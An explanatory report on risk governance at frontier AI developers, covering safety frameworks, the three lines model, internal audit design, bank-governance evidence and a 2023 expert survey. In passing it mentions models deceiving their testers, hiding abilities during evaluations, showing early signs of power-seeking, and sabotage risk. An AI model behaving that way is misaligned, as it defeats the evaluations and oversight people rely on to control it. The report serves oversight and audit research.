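# Risk governance at frontier AI developers: what it is, how it is assessed, and whether the evidence shows gaps

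## What is risk governance, and how does it differ from risk management?

Risk governance determines who in an organisation is responsible for its risks, who can overrule whom in decisions about them, and who checks that the risks are being managed. Risk management is the work of finding, measuring and reducing those risks. Companies, especially banks, adopted the term "risk governance" after the financial crisis that began in 2007. More recently, researchers have applied it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

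Such a company is usually called a frontier AI developer. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses the term for any organisation that develops frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. His main examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The concern is that such a model could help someone break into computer systems or acquire a biological weapon, or could one day act against its makers' wishes. Another concern is that such abilities can appear during training without anyone planning them.

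Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to publish their own by February 2025. Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can read and score them. But a framework only states what a company intends to do, and the company's actual risk management may be better or worse.

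### The four components of Campos and colleagues

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the organisation SaferAI, adapted methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Their proposed framework has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

Risk identification means working out what could go wrong. Developers start from lists of known risks in the research literature. They then look for unlisted risks through open-ended red teaming, in which people attack the model without a fixed list of dangers. Finally, they write scenarios that lead step by step from something the model can do to a harm in the world.

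Risk analysis and evaluation begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. A tolerance might be a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This chance can't be measured directly from the model, so the developer translates it into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often users manage to get around them. An if-then rule links each risk indicator to a control indicator. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (the risk threshold), the developer must have a certain level of protection against theft of the model (the control threshold) to keep the yearly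 chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

Risk treatment means putting safeguards in place and monitoring whether they work. Some safeguards control who can access the model itself. Others, such as input and output filters or customer identity checks, limit what users can do with it. For models clearly capable of serious harm, the paper also calls for positive evidence that they will not cause it. It adds that, as of early 2025, nobody had shown how to provide such evidence to a high standard for large language models.

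Risk management involves identifying, analysing and treating risks. Risk governance allocates those tasks and checks on them. Campos and colleagues describe it as defining "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". One of their rules shows why governance needs separate attention. If a developer cannot reach the required control threshold, it must put development on hold. The rule is complete as risk management, but it does not specify who must declare that the company has missed the threshold or who must order the pause. It also helps to have a third person who would notice if the order never came.

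They sort the arrangements that supply these people into six categories: decision-making by senior managers, experts who advise and challenge those managers, a culture in which staff speak up, board oversight, audit, and external disclosure. Many large companies organize some of these arrangements using the Three Lines Model, which separates the people who own risks from those who challenge the owners and those who check independently.

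### A dangerous result shortly before a release

Suppose a fictional developer plans to release a model in nine days. Under its safety framework, a model that solves at least 60% of a set of 50 hacking tasks may be released only with safeguards that stop at least 99% of misuse attempts. The test team reports that the model has solved 33 tasks, or 66%. The safeguards currently stop 97% of misuse attempts.

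The first management question is whether the test is valid. The tasks may have leaked into the training data, in which case the model may be reproducing memorized answers instead of solving the tasks. The grading script may contain a mistake. The score is also subject to statistical noise. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter, the standard error of the score is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 50), about 6.7 percentage points, so the 60% threshold lies within one standard error of the result. Testing on more tasks would reduce this error. If the result holds up, somebody has to estimate which attackers would gain from the model and how much, then choose a sufficient safeguard, which could be a stricter filter, a release to vetted customers only, or a delay while engineers retrain the model. People with the right expertise can answer these questions or at least say how unsure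 they are.

The governance questions are of another sort.

- Whom must the test team tell, and how soon? Does the news stop at the team's own manager or does it reach the board?
- Who can stop the release, and does that person's standing in the company depend on the release date?
- Who checks the team's result, and does the checker answer to the same manager as the team?
- Who may change the threshold from 60% to 70%, or decide that 97 is close enough to 99, and to whom must they justify it?

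Answering these questions requires no knowledge of hacking. The company could have settled them all before it trained the model, and there is good reason to do so, because by Tuesday everybody knows which answers would let the release go ahead.

The noise in the test matters for both risk management and risk governance, because someone has to decide how to interpret a score of 66% with an error of almost 7 points. Campos and colleagues want tests to give upper-bound estimates of what a model can do, so that uncertainty raises the estimated risk. A team under deadline pressure could just as easily treat the same uncertainty as permission to carry on. Schuett notes that the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards fell short. Because a pause would be extremely costly, he argues, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude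 that the safeguards are adequate. He adds that researchers may play down a worrying result without being aware of it.

The same company could instead have excellent risk management and poor governance. The test team writes 150 fresh tasks, measures a score of 65%, and reduces the standard error to about 4 points. It recommends a month's delay while engineers improve the filter. The recommendation goes to the executive in charge of the product, who has promised customers a date. The company's rules don't give anyone else the power to stop a release or prevent the executive from changing the threshold. The executive raises it to 70% and releases the model on time, so the team's good technical work has no effect on the release. The board hears about it months later, if at all.

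In the reverse case, the company has a board committee for risk, an executive with a veto, an independent checker, and a rule that only the board may change a threshold. But the test team gives the model only one attempt at each task and none of the software tools a real attacker would use. The model solves 15 of 50 tasks when it could have solved 33. Everyone who should see the result gets it promptly and signs off, and the company releases the model with weak safeguards. To prevent this failure, Campos and colleagues ask testers to put in as much effort as a potential attacker would.

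Good governance should repair weak risk management over time, because it includes someone whose job is to ask whether the tests were any good, but a good test team cannot give itself a veto. Schuett argues for internal audit, a team independent of senior management that tells the board whether risk management works, but he concedes that its benefits depend on individuals being able to recognise ineffective practices. This is difficult in AI. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current quantitative methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk below the tolerance, and auditors cannot require a better method until someone develops one.

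### Two meanings of "risk governance"

Anyone who looks the term up will find two literatures that use it for different things.

The older meaning of risk governance concerns how societies deal with risk. According to *Framing risk governance* (Stein, Wiedemann and Bouten, 2019), the first papers appeared around the turn of the millennium, and the European Commission took up the topic as a challenge for society at large. The typical subjects were nuclear waste, climate change and pandemics. *Risk governance* (Van Asselt and Renn, 2011) applies the term to the ways in which many public and private actors deal with uncertain, complex or ambiguous risks. It proposes three principles: communication and inclusion, integration, and reflection. The International Risk Governance Council, a non-profit organisation founded in 2003, works in the same tradition. Its framework (IRGC, 2017) makes management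 one phase of governance, after pre-assessment, appraisal, and characterisation and evaluation, with communication and the involvement of affected people throughout. The Council's worked examples include self-driving cars and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. No single company could resolve the risks of either.

The corporate use of the term is narrower. *Why firms implement risk governance* (Lundqvist, 2015) defines risk governance as "the direction and control of the risk management system". ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". Both definitions involve direction and control, but risk management applies them to the organisation and risk governance to its risk management system.

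Lundqvist developed her definition while trying to explain enterprise risk management (ERM), the practice of managing all of a company's risks through one coordinated system. Traditionally, each department manages its own risks. For example, finance staff hedge against currency swings and a factory manager tracks injuries, with little communication between them. Lundqvist describes ERM as this traditional risk management plus risk governance, because nobody can combine risks from across a company without rules about responsibility and reporting. *A theory of enterprise risk management* (2019) divides ERM slightly differently, into risk governance, which deals with the problem that managers may not act in the interest of those they work for, and risk aggregation, which deals with the problem of gathering scattered information.

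Her evidence is a survey that asked 145 listed Nordic companies how far they had implemented various elements of ERM. A factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to vary together, supported two separate components, traditional risk management and risk governance. Smaller companies had less risk governance, and so did companies whose chief executive sat on the board. Lundqvist suggests that companies may adopt risk governance to monitor their managers, which might explain why there is less of it when the chief executive is one of the people doing the monitoring. The findings are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because they are correlations in self-reported data.

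From here on, this report uses "risk governance" in its corporate sense, which covers what happens inside a developer and the outside checks on it. The societal questions remain, such as whether the hospitals and power companies that might be attacked in the release example had any say in the 60% figure. The corporate sense can also leave out harm to outsiders. Companies developed ERM to protect their own objectives, and ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". By that definition, a developer would count a late release as a risk, but would count an attack on a stranger's hospital only if it ended up hurting the company. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to include risks to society from their products in the risks they disclose. Governance at frontier AI developers has to cover those risks too if it is to be of much use to anyone outside the company.

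### Where the boundary lies

The line between risk management and risk governance is less firm than the definitions suggest. ISO treats both as parts of risk management. Its standard places roles, authorities, responsibilities and accountabilities in the "framework", and risk identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment in the "process". Campos and colleagues draw much the same line and also count governance as a component of risk management in the broad sense. However, they place monitoring under treatment, while *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves out monitoring, communication and reporting, noting that other recent proposals present these as risk governance. A team that monitors for misuse after a release may therefore be doing either governance or treatment, depending on the scheme.

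Campos and colleagues made risk governance a separate component because AI has little regulation and its risk management is young. A 2005 review of risk management standards had included the governance structure in an initial planning step, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already separated it as the "Govern" function in its AI framework. In aviation, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, so aircraft makers do not choose the number. When Campos and colleagues were writing, AI developers set their own risk tolerance, mostly without stating it. Who inside the company may choose or change that tolerance therefore matters more than it would at an aircraft maker.

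Assessing risk governance and risk management separately also makes it easier to see what failed. In both versions of the hypothetical release, a dangerous model goes out with weak safeguards, but one company needs someone who can veto the release and the other needs a better test. A single grade for "risk management" would hide that difference.

Stein and colleagues describe companies in which risk management and corporate governance work in isolation from each other. Risk managers deal with problems at lower levels and filter them out before they reach top management, which then makes strategic decisions without that information, while governance becomes box-ticking. They cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case where both functions had ample resources and neither reacted sufficiently. They want risk governance to connect the two, a more ambitious role than Lundqvist gives it. An AI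 developer could create the same problem by staffing its governance with people who cannot understand a test report.

The distinction is also hard to measure. In *Guest editorial*, Hiebl (2019) writes that it "remains unclear" how to tell risk governance from ERM empirically. He notes that Lundqvist herself describes her survey items for risk governance as typical characteristics of ERM, so her two components may partly reflect her choice of questions. The distinction is sound enough for asking who can stop a release, but less reliable for measuring how much more risk governance one company has than another.

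Corporate governance is broader than risk governance. It covers how a company is directed and held to account, including who sits on the board, what executives earn and how the accounts are checked. Lundqvist calls risk governance the marriage of corporate governance and risk management, and most of its mechanisms come from corporate governance. Boards have also taken on more risk governance. *Research Insights About Risk Governance*, by Viscelli, Beasley and Hermanson, describes boards as answerable both for approving management's risk processes and for assessing the risks those processes identify. The second duty is close to risk management. Whether an ordinary board decision counts as risk governance depends on how it affects decisions about risk. Setting the chief executive's pay is normally only corporate governance, but a bonus that depends on releasing a model by a certain date is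 also risk governance, because it affects who will be willing to stop the release.

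## Which roles and bodies make up risk governance, and do they reduce risk?

In the example of the release nine days away, the test team did careful work, but an executive overrode it because the company's rules gave nobody else the power to object. Banks, insurers and manufacturers have developed roles and bodies to prevent this: a risk committee of the board, a senior risk officer, a central risk team, internal auditors, and fixed channels for reporting bad news upwards. Most listed companies arrange them according to the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association. The model was called the "Three Lines of Defense" until 2020.

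Huibers (2015) surveyed 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, and 75% reported that their organisation followed the model. Bantleon and colleagues (2021) surveyed 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 88% reported the same. The surveys would have included almost no companies without internal auditors, so the model is probably less common than these figures suggest.

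### The three lines at an AI developer

The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks. At an AI developer, it includes research leads, the engineers who train the models, product managers, and the engineers who protect the model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model). Responsibility extends up to an executive such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientist. In the release example, the test team, the people building the filter and the product executive all belong to the first line.

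The second line helps and challenges the first. Its members are risk managers, compliance lawyers, the staff who draft and maintain the safety framework, and specialists who know, for instance, what a would-be bioterrorist can already find in a library. In the example, they would help the test team choose sensible hacking tasks. They would also ask the product executive why 97% protection is good enough when the framework requires 99%.

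Internal auditors make up the third line. They would check whether the testers followed their own protocol, whether the second line really challenged the result, and whether the person who moved the threshold had the authority to do so. They would not normally repeat the hacking test itself. They would then report to the board. Outside the company, further checks come from external auditors, regulators and hired evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities.

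Which line someone is in depends on what they do, not on their job title. A lawyer who can approve or block a release makes first-line decisions, while one who only writes opinions about it is in the second line. Safety researchers are the hardest to place. As Schuett points out, the people who develop a model often run the tests for dangerous abilities during its training, which puts those tests in the first line. Before a release, a separate team may test the model again with prompts the developers have never seen, which is closer to second-line work. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team is tasked with showing how the company's own alignment strategies could fail. Its work resembles an auditor's, but the team would count as a third line only if it reported to the board and senior management had no say over its findings.

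### The bodies, the officers and the routes between them

A board risk committee is a standing group of directors who oversee risk management. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking reform after the financial crisis, required one at larger banks, and its rules are among the most exact definitions of such a committee. According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), the committee must be separate from other committees, have an independent director as chair and meet at least once a quarter. All of its members must understand risk management, and one must be an expert. An AI developer copying these rules would also want at least one member who can spot weaknesses in a capability test, such as giving the model only one attempt at each task.

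The chief risk officer (CRO) is the senior executive responsible for risk management across the company. Under the same American rules, the CRO must have experience in assessing the bank's risks and must report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Reporting to the committee matters because the CRO may object to the chief executive's plans.

A central risk function is the team, usually under the CRO, that collects information about risks from every department. It exists because problems that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. Suppose the test team knows that a new model is unusually good at hacking, and the security team knows that it will have to switch off part of its monitoring for two weeks to replace it. Each team may reasonably accept its own problem, but only someone who knows about both can see that those two weeks are a bad time to give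 500 employees access to the model.

Escalation routes are rules about who must be told what, and how soon. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a RAND study that drew on interviews and five tabletop exercises, recommends that frontier developers maintain distinct AI risk functions and formal escalation routes. A usable route needs a trigger (e.g. any score over the threshold), a recipient (e.g. the chief risk officer), a deadline (e.g. the same day) and a way to bypass the recipient if the concern is about them.

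Whether anyone uses the escalation route depends on risk culture, the shared habits that decide whether staff notice, raise and act on risks. A company can appoint a chief risk officer quickly, but the appointment doesn't by itself create those habits. If the last engineer who escalated a result lost a promotion over it, staff probably won't use the written procedure, and an outsider couldn't tell that from reading it.

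### Why a board needs two reports

Directors have great formal power, including the power to replace the chief executive. But most non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company largely from the managers they supervise, who may tell them what they want to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives (the agents) do the work and hold the information.

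Schuett proposes giving the board two separate reports. The chief risk officer (CRO) reports how much risk there is and what managers have done about it, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports how far the board can trust the CRO's account.

A simple calculation shows why the second report is useful. Suppose that one planned release in ten is unsafe and that managers never raise a false alarm. If managers detect and report 90% of the unsafe releases, the chance that a release they have cleared is unsafe is (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1%. If they detect and report only 30%, the chance is (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9), or about 7%. The directors receive the same all-clear in both cases and cannot tell from it whether the risk is 1% or 7%. An auditor who has examined how the company runs its tests, and what happened to earlier bad results, can give them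 some idea.

Boards also hear from compliance staff, quality controllers and external auditors, and too many uncoordinated reports can give directors what the audit literature calls "assurance fatigue". Uncoordinated checks can also leave gaps. Schuett gives the example of a board that believes the company's safety framework is effective without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. He therefore wants a developer's evaluators and auditors to use the same terms and thresholds, and to report jointly where possible.

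### The case for internal audit, and its limits

Before Schuett's work, a 2023 expert survey had included internal audit at frontier AI developers only as one item in a longer list of practices. Schuett argues that internal audit would bring three benefits.

The first is that auditors would find risk management practices that don't work. He names four ways a developer's model evaluations can mislead, and something an auditor could do about each.

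- The developer may never test for some dangerous ability. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and ask industry bodies what other developers test for.
- Results from the laboratory may not carry over to real use. Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would show how much weight decision-makers should give them.
- The people who built the model may interpret its results too kindly. Auditors could sit in on the discussion and challenge them.
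- A test of behaviour may not reveal why the model behaved as it did, which matters if models learn to deceive their testers. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves.

Auditors could also hire outsiders to try to breach the company's security. They could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its own safety framework.

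The second benefit is a better-informed board. This matters because some developers give their boards decisions to make. OpenAI's framework allowed the board to overrule management, and Anthropic's required the board to approve changes. Schuett mentions OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, in which directors reportedly felt the chief executive had withheld information from them, but he concedes that nobody can say whether an audit function would have changed anything.

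Third, internal audit can give whistleblowers a safe place to go. In Schuett's example, an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal auditors don't answer to the research lead, and because they work for the company, the engineer can show them material that would be dangerous to publish. Schuett admits that this is not a typical job for internal audit. It also helps only if the auditors are actually independent of management.

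Schuett also sees three limits. One is that internal audit can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in those assessments, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that a delay can also benefit the company, citing the 9% fall in the share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument applies to failures that customers and investors can see, but it is weaker for harm to strangers that nobody traces back to the model, because the company may never face any consequences.

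The second limit is capture. Internal audit is formally independent of senior management, but managers find informal ways to influence it. Schuett therefore wants external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards to work alongside it. His list of what makes internal audits succeed, adapted from research on audits of computer systems, includes support from senior management, so the auditors depend on people they may have to criticize.

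The third limit is skill. Few people know both auditing and AI, and when Schuett was writing, nobody had developed a method for auditing frontier AI. He suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

The shortage of skill affects some of the proposed work much more than the rest. An auditor needs rare expertise to judge whether a model hid its abilities during a test. The auditor needs access, persistence and a board that reads the report to find out whether the company ran the tests it had promised, and who approved skipping any. Schuett's case is most convincing for this second kind of work.

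### How a developer could set one up

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) turn the argument into a set of design choices. Their comparison of the options is theoretical, because they had no existing audit function at a frontier developer to study. The first choice is scope, which they divide into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
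|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities; whether filters and refusals hold up under attack | Fast, because attacks and models keep changing | High |
| System | Protection of model weights, access controls, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | At a medium pace | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, how staff escalate problems, whether the board sees results | Slowly | Low |

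Auditors can't rely on one level alone. At the system level, they can establish that staff would detect an attempt to get around the safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed. At the governance level, they may rate a procedure highly even though it has no effect on the systems themselves. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit agency that had risk registers and incident-handling policies but failed to patch known weaknesses, which attackers exploited in a huge data breach in 2017.

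The second choice is whether employees or an outside firm should do the audits. Employees know the company and can see secret material on its own secure systems, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Auditors who come from the safety team may have to audit controls they designed, so they need a cooling-off period first. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it has to receive sensitive information and may want to sell consultancy to the same client. Between 2018 and 2024, the online bank Monzo moved from fully outsourced audit to a mixture, and then to a largely in-house team.

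Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixture for AI developers, in which a chief audit executive inside the company reports to the board, proposes a yearly plan for the board to approve, and brings in specialists when needed. The most secret material can stay with the internal staff. They cite as an example METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. This protects secrets but makes the reviewer depend on what the company chooses to answer, much as part-time directors depend on executives.

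The third choice is when to audit. Audit teams in most industries look at high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would see about one release in three. Quarterly audits would take a lot of time from the safety staff being audited. As a compromise, the paper suggests yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones for the fastest-changing risks, and short special reviews after a shock. A special review still takes six to eight weeks, far too long for the company with nine days to go. Auditors could have helped that company only by examining its release procedure months earlier.

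Finally, the developer must decide what the auditors may see. Organisation charts and policies carry little security risk, but auditors learn little from them about what really happens. They can learn much more from staff interviews, incident records, logs and code, but a leak of this material could do much more damage. Proposed compromises include tiers of access, time limits, and "clean rooms" in which auditors can read material but not take it away.

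### Objections to the model

Arndorfer and Minto (2015) studied how the three lines had failed at banks and found four weaknesses. First-line staff earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. Second-line staff are too close to first-line staff and pick up their attitudes. Second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line, and internal auditors may lack the knowledge to notice this. All four weaknesses could easily occur at an AI developer, where the people best able to question a researcher are usually other researchers, who hold shares in the same company and want the same model to succeed.

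One proposal adds a fourth line to the three lines model, made up of supervisory authorities and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. Leech and Hanlon (2016) went further with "five lines of assurance", which give the chief executive and the board explicit duties. An older complaint about the original model, discussed by Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), is that when several people are in charge of a risk, each may assume that another is dealing with it. Extra lines could make this worse. Davies and Zhivitskaya still rate the three lines as the most carefully worked-out system so far, but describe its effectiveness as untested.

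Most of these criticisms are about how companies staff the three lines and reward the people in them. A research lead whose bonus depends on the release date would want the release just as much at a company that didn't use the three lines model. The criticism that the model creates a false sense of security is harder to answer, because a director who sees three lines on a chart may stop asking questions they would otherwise have asked.

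Another objection is that structures from banking don't suit fast AI research. A bank can estimate how many borrowers will default from millions of past loans, whereas a developer may have to assess an ability that no model had last year. Developers' teams also reorganise often, and the same researcher may build and test a model, so those roles are hard to separate. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, which could make an audit of its procedures out of date long before the next one.

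Schuett accepts that developers would have to adapt existing practice, and Gomez and colleagues propose audits at different speeds for different levels. The objection that methods go out of date is strong at the model level, where a method may be useless within months. It is much weaker against a rule that the person who promised customers a date may not also change the safety threshold, because that rule takes a page to write and still applies when a developer trains a bigger model.

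### What happened at the banks

Ellul (2015) recounts in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* that inquiries into the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 named failures of banks' governance and risk management functions among its key causes. Researchers have since used bank data to study whether banks with better governance and risk management structures have lower risk.

The most favourable evidence comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They built a risk management index for 72 large listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. The index includes whether a bank has a chief risk officer (CRO), whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives, how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's, how often the board's risk committee meets, and whether its members have worked in banking. The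 main outcome is tail risk, which they define as the average loss on the bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about a dozen days.

Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. The pattern also holds in comparisons of the same bank across years from 1995 to 2010, so fixed differences between banks cannot explain it. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) estimated that a one standard deviation rise in the index went with a 0.62 standard deviation fall in tail risk. That is a large effect, though the earlier paper measured tail risk on the stock market's worst days instead of the bank's.

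A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and respect its risk managers, in which case the index would reflect the bank's culture rather than cause its lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for evidence of this in how banks responded to Russia's 1998 default. The banks with the highest tail risk that year did not strengthen their controls the most, as would be expected if banks learned from losses. Their index stayed lower than other banks' from 1999 to 2009. This suggests that culture persists and shapes both the risks and the controls. After further statistical tests, the two researchers concluded that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole association, but they also call the two explanations very difficult to separate.

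Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied who the CRO reports to in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected data on 372 US banks and could establish detailed reporting lines for 85 of them. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board lost significantly less shareholder value between July 2007 and December 2008, and banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others. This fits the theory well, but most of the other risk governance measures showed no significant relation to performance. Testing seven unrelated measures at the usual 5% level gives about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of at least one false positive. The chance is smaller here because the measures are related and the finding survived several checks, but it is still reason enough not to base a policy on this study alone.

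Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and did worse on some measures. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholder wealth, and so to take risks that looked profitable. Better oversight makes a company safer only if the overseers want it to be safer. If an AI developer's directors mainly want to beat competitors, they could be very well informed and use that information to speed up development.

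The Dodd-Frank Act offered a better test of cause, because it forced some banks to create bodies that they had not chosen to create. Banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a CRO. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared the banks that had to change with similar banks that already complied, in a sample of 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Their equation is

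Risk = β₀ + β₁ Treated + β₂ After + β₃ (Treated × After) + controls

where "Treated" marks the banks that had to change and "After" the years after the law. The coefficient β₃ therefore measures how much more, or less, risk changed at the banks that had to change.

Risk fell substantially after 2010 both at banks with new risk committees and at the comparison banks, so the decline is not by itself evidence that committees reduce risk. The estimated effect (β₃) was close to zero for risk committees. For CROs it was positive, equivalent to a 23% increase over the median bank's risk. A comparison of banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold also found no significant effect of committees.

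The samples are tiny. Only 14 banks had to add a committee and only 4 had to add a CRO, so the 23% could mostly reflect the circumstances of those four banks. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. With so few banks, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit, and it provides no evidence about banks that chose to set up a committee.

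Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, similarly found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a CRO. They attribute this to "moral licensing", in which managers feel free to take more risk because someone else is now watching it. Hines and Peters (2015), in *Voluntary Risk Management Committee Formation*, concluded that the risk management committees financial institutions voluntarily formed between 1994 and 2008 had a largely symbolic effect.

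These results can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli defined a risk officer so broadly that every bank in their sample had one by 2008, so their index mostly reflects how much pay, expertise and attention the risk function received. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had the committee or the officer at all. Plausibly, standing and expertise reduce risk and a title alone does not. Neither claim is firmly established, because the first rests on correlations that a bank's culture might partly explain and the second on a handful of banks.

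The evidence that internal audit reduces risk is even thinner. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed the heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk, but this may have been because the auditors fixed something or because their visit reassured the managers.

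None of these numbers carries over directly to AI developers. Bank researchers can observe a share price every trading day, and it eventually reflects the bank's bad bets. An AI developer could run a large risk for years without any loss appearing in its accounts, and much of any harm might fall on people who own no shares. The reasons to expect a weak risk function to fail carry over better. Ellul and Yerramilli argue that traders can raise their pay by taking risks outsiders can't see, so someone inside the bank must have the power to restrain them. Outsiders have at least as much trouble seeing what an unreleased model can do.

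## What did the 2023 expert survey find about risk governance?

In the spring of 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked a group of experts whether AI developers ought to adopt 50 possible practices, including several in risk governance. They published the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). All seven researchers were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, and Schuett also wrote the article arguing for internal audit. Researchers can check whether banks with strong risk officers lost less money, but nobody could do anything similar for AI developers at the time. GPT-4 was a few weeks old and none of the leading developers had published a safety framework, so outsiders also couldn't score the companies' stated plans, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later did for 12 of them.

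The survey was about "AGI labs", meaning organisations with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic fit this definition. The researchers also included Microsoft and Meta because both companies do similar research.

### The respondents and the questions

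The researchers invited 92 experts and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a response rate of 55.4%. They used a purposive sample, choosing people for their expertise instead of at random. They selected sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. According to the paper's text, 25 respondents worked at labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society (think tanks and other non-profits).

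Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of them gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI. The affiliations of the other 18 respondents are not public, so the "lab" answers could come largely from one company.

Each statement took the form "AGI labs should...". The researchers drew the 50 practices from what labs already did or planned to do, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or chose "I don't know". They had to respond to 30 statements and could skip the other 20.

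The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which allows only about 22 seconds per statement even for someone who skipped all the optional ones. That is long enough to judge whether an idea sounds good, but not to work out how a company would carry it out or what it would cost. The researchers also invited the same 92 people to a one-hour workshop on best practices on 5 May, three days before the survey closed, so some may have responded after discussing the subject with colleagues.

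### Support for the governance practices

All but one of the proposed practices had majority support. The exception was notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model. On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should adopt a given practice. The most popular practices were technical or external checks. For example, 50 of 51 respondents agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, and the same number supported third-party audits of models.

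Five statements concerned the main bodies and arrangements of risk governance. In the table, "agree" and "disagree" each combine the "somewhat" and "strongly" answers.

| "AGI labs should..." | Agree | Neither | Disagree | "I don't know" | Agree, leaving out "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "have a board risk committee" | 30 of 37 (81.1%) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 of 33 (90.9%) |
| "have a chief risk officer (CRO)" | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 30 of 34 (88.2%) |
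| "have an internal audit team" | 44 of 51 (86.3%) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |
| "commission third-party audits of their governance structures" | 32 of 37 (86.5%) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 32 of 35 (91.4%) |
| "implement an enterprise risk management (ERM) framework" | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 6 | 3 | 13 | 29 of 38 (76.3%) |

Most of these statements defined their terms. The board committee had to be permanent and oversee the lab's risk management practices, and the CRO was "a senior executive who is responsible for risk management". The internal audit statement was the most demanding, because it required the team to be independent of senior management and to report directly to the board. The ERM statement gave ISO 31000 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework as examples. It also required the framework to "primarily focus on the lab's impact on society",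 whereas conventional ERM focuses on the company's own objectives.

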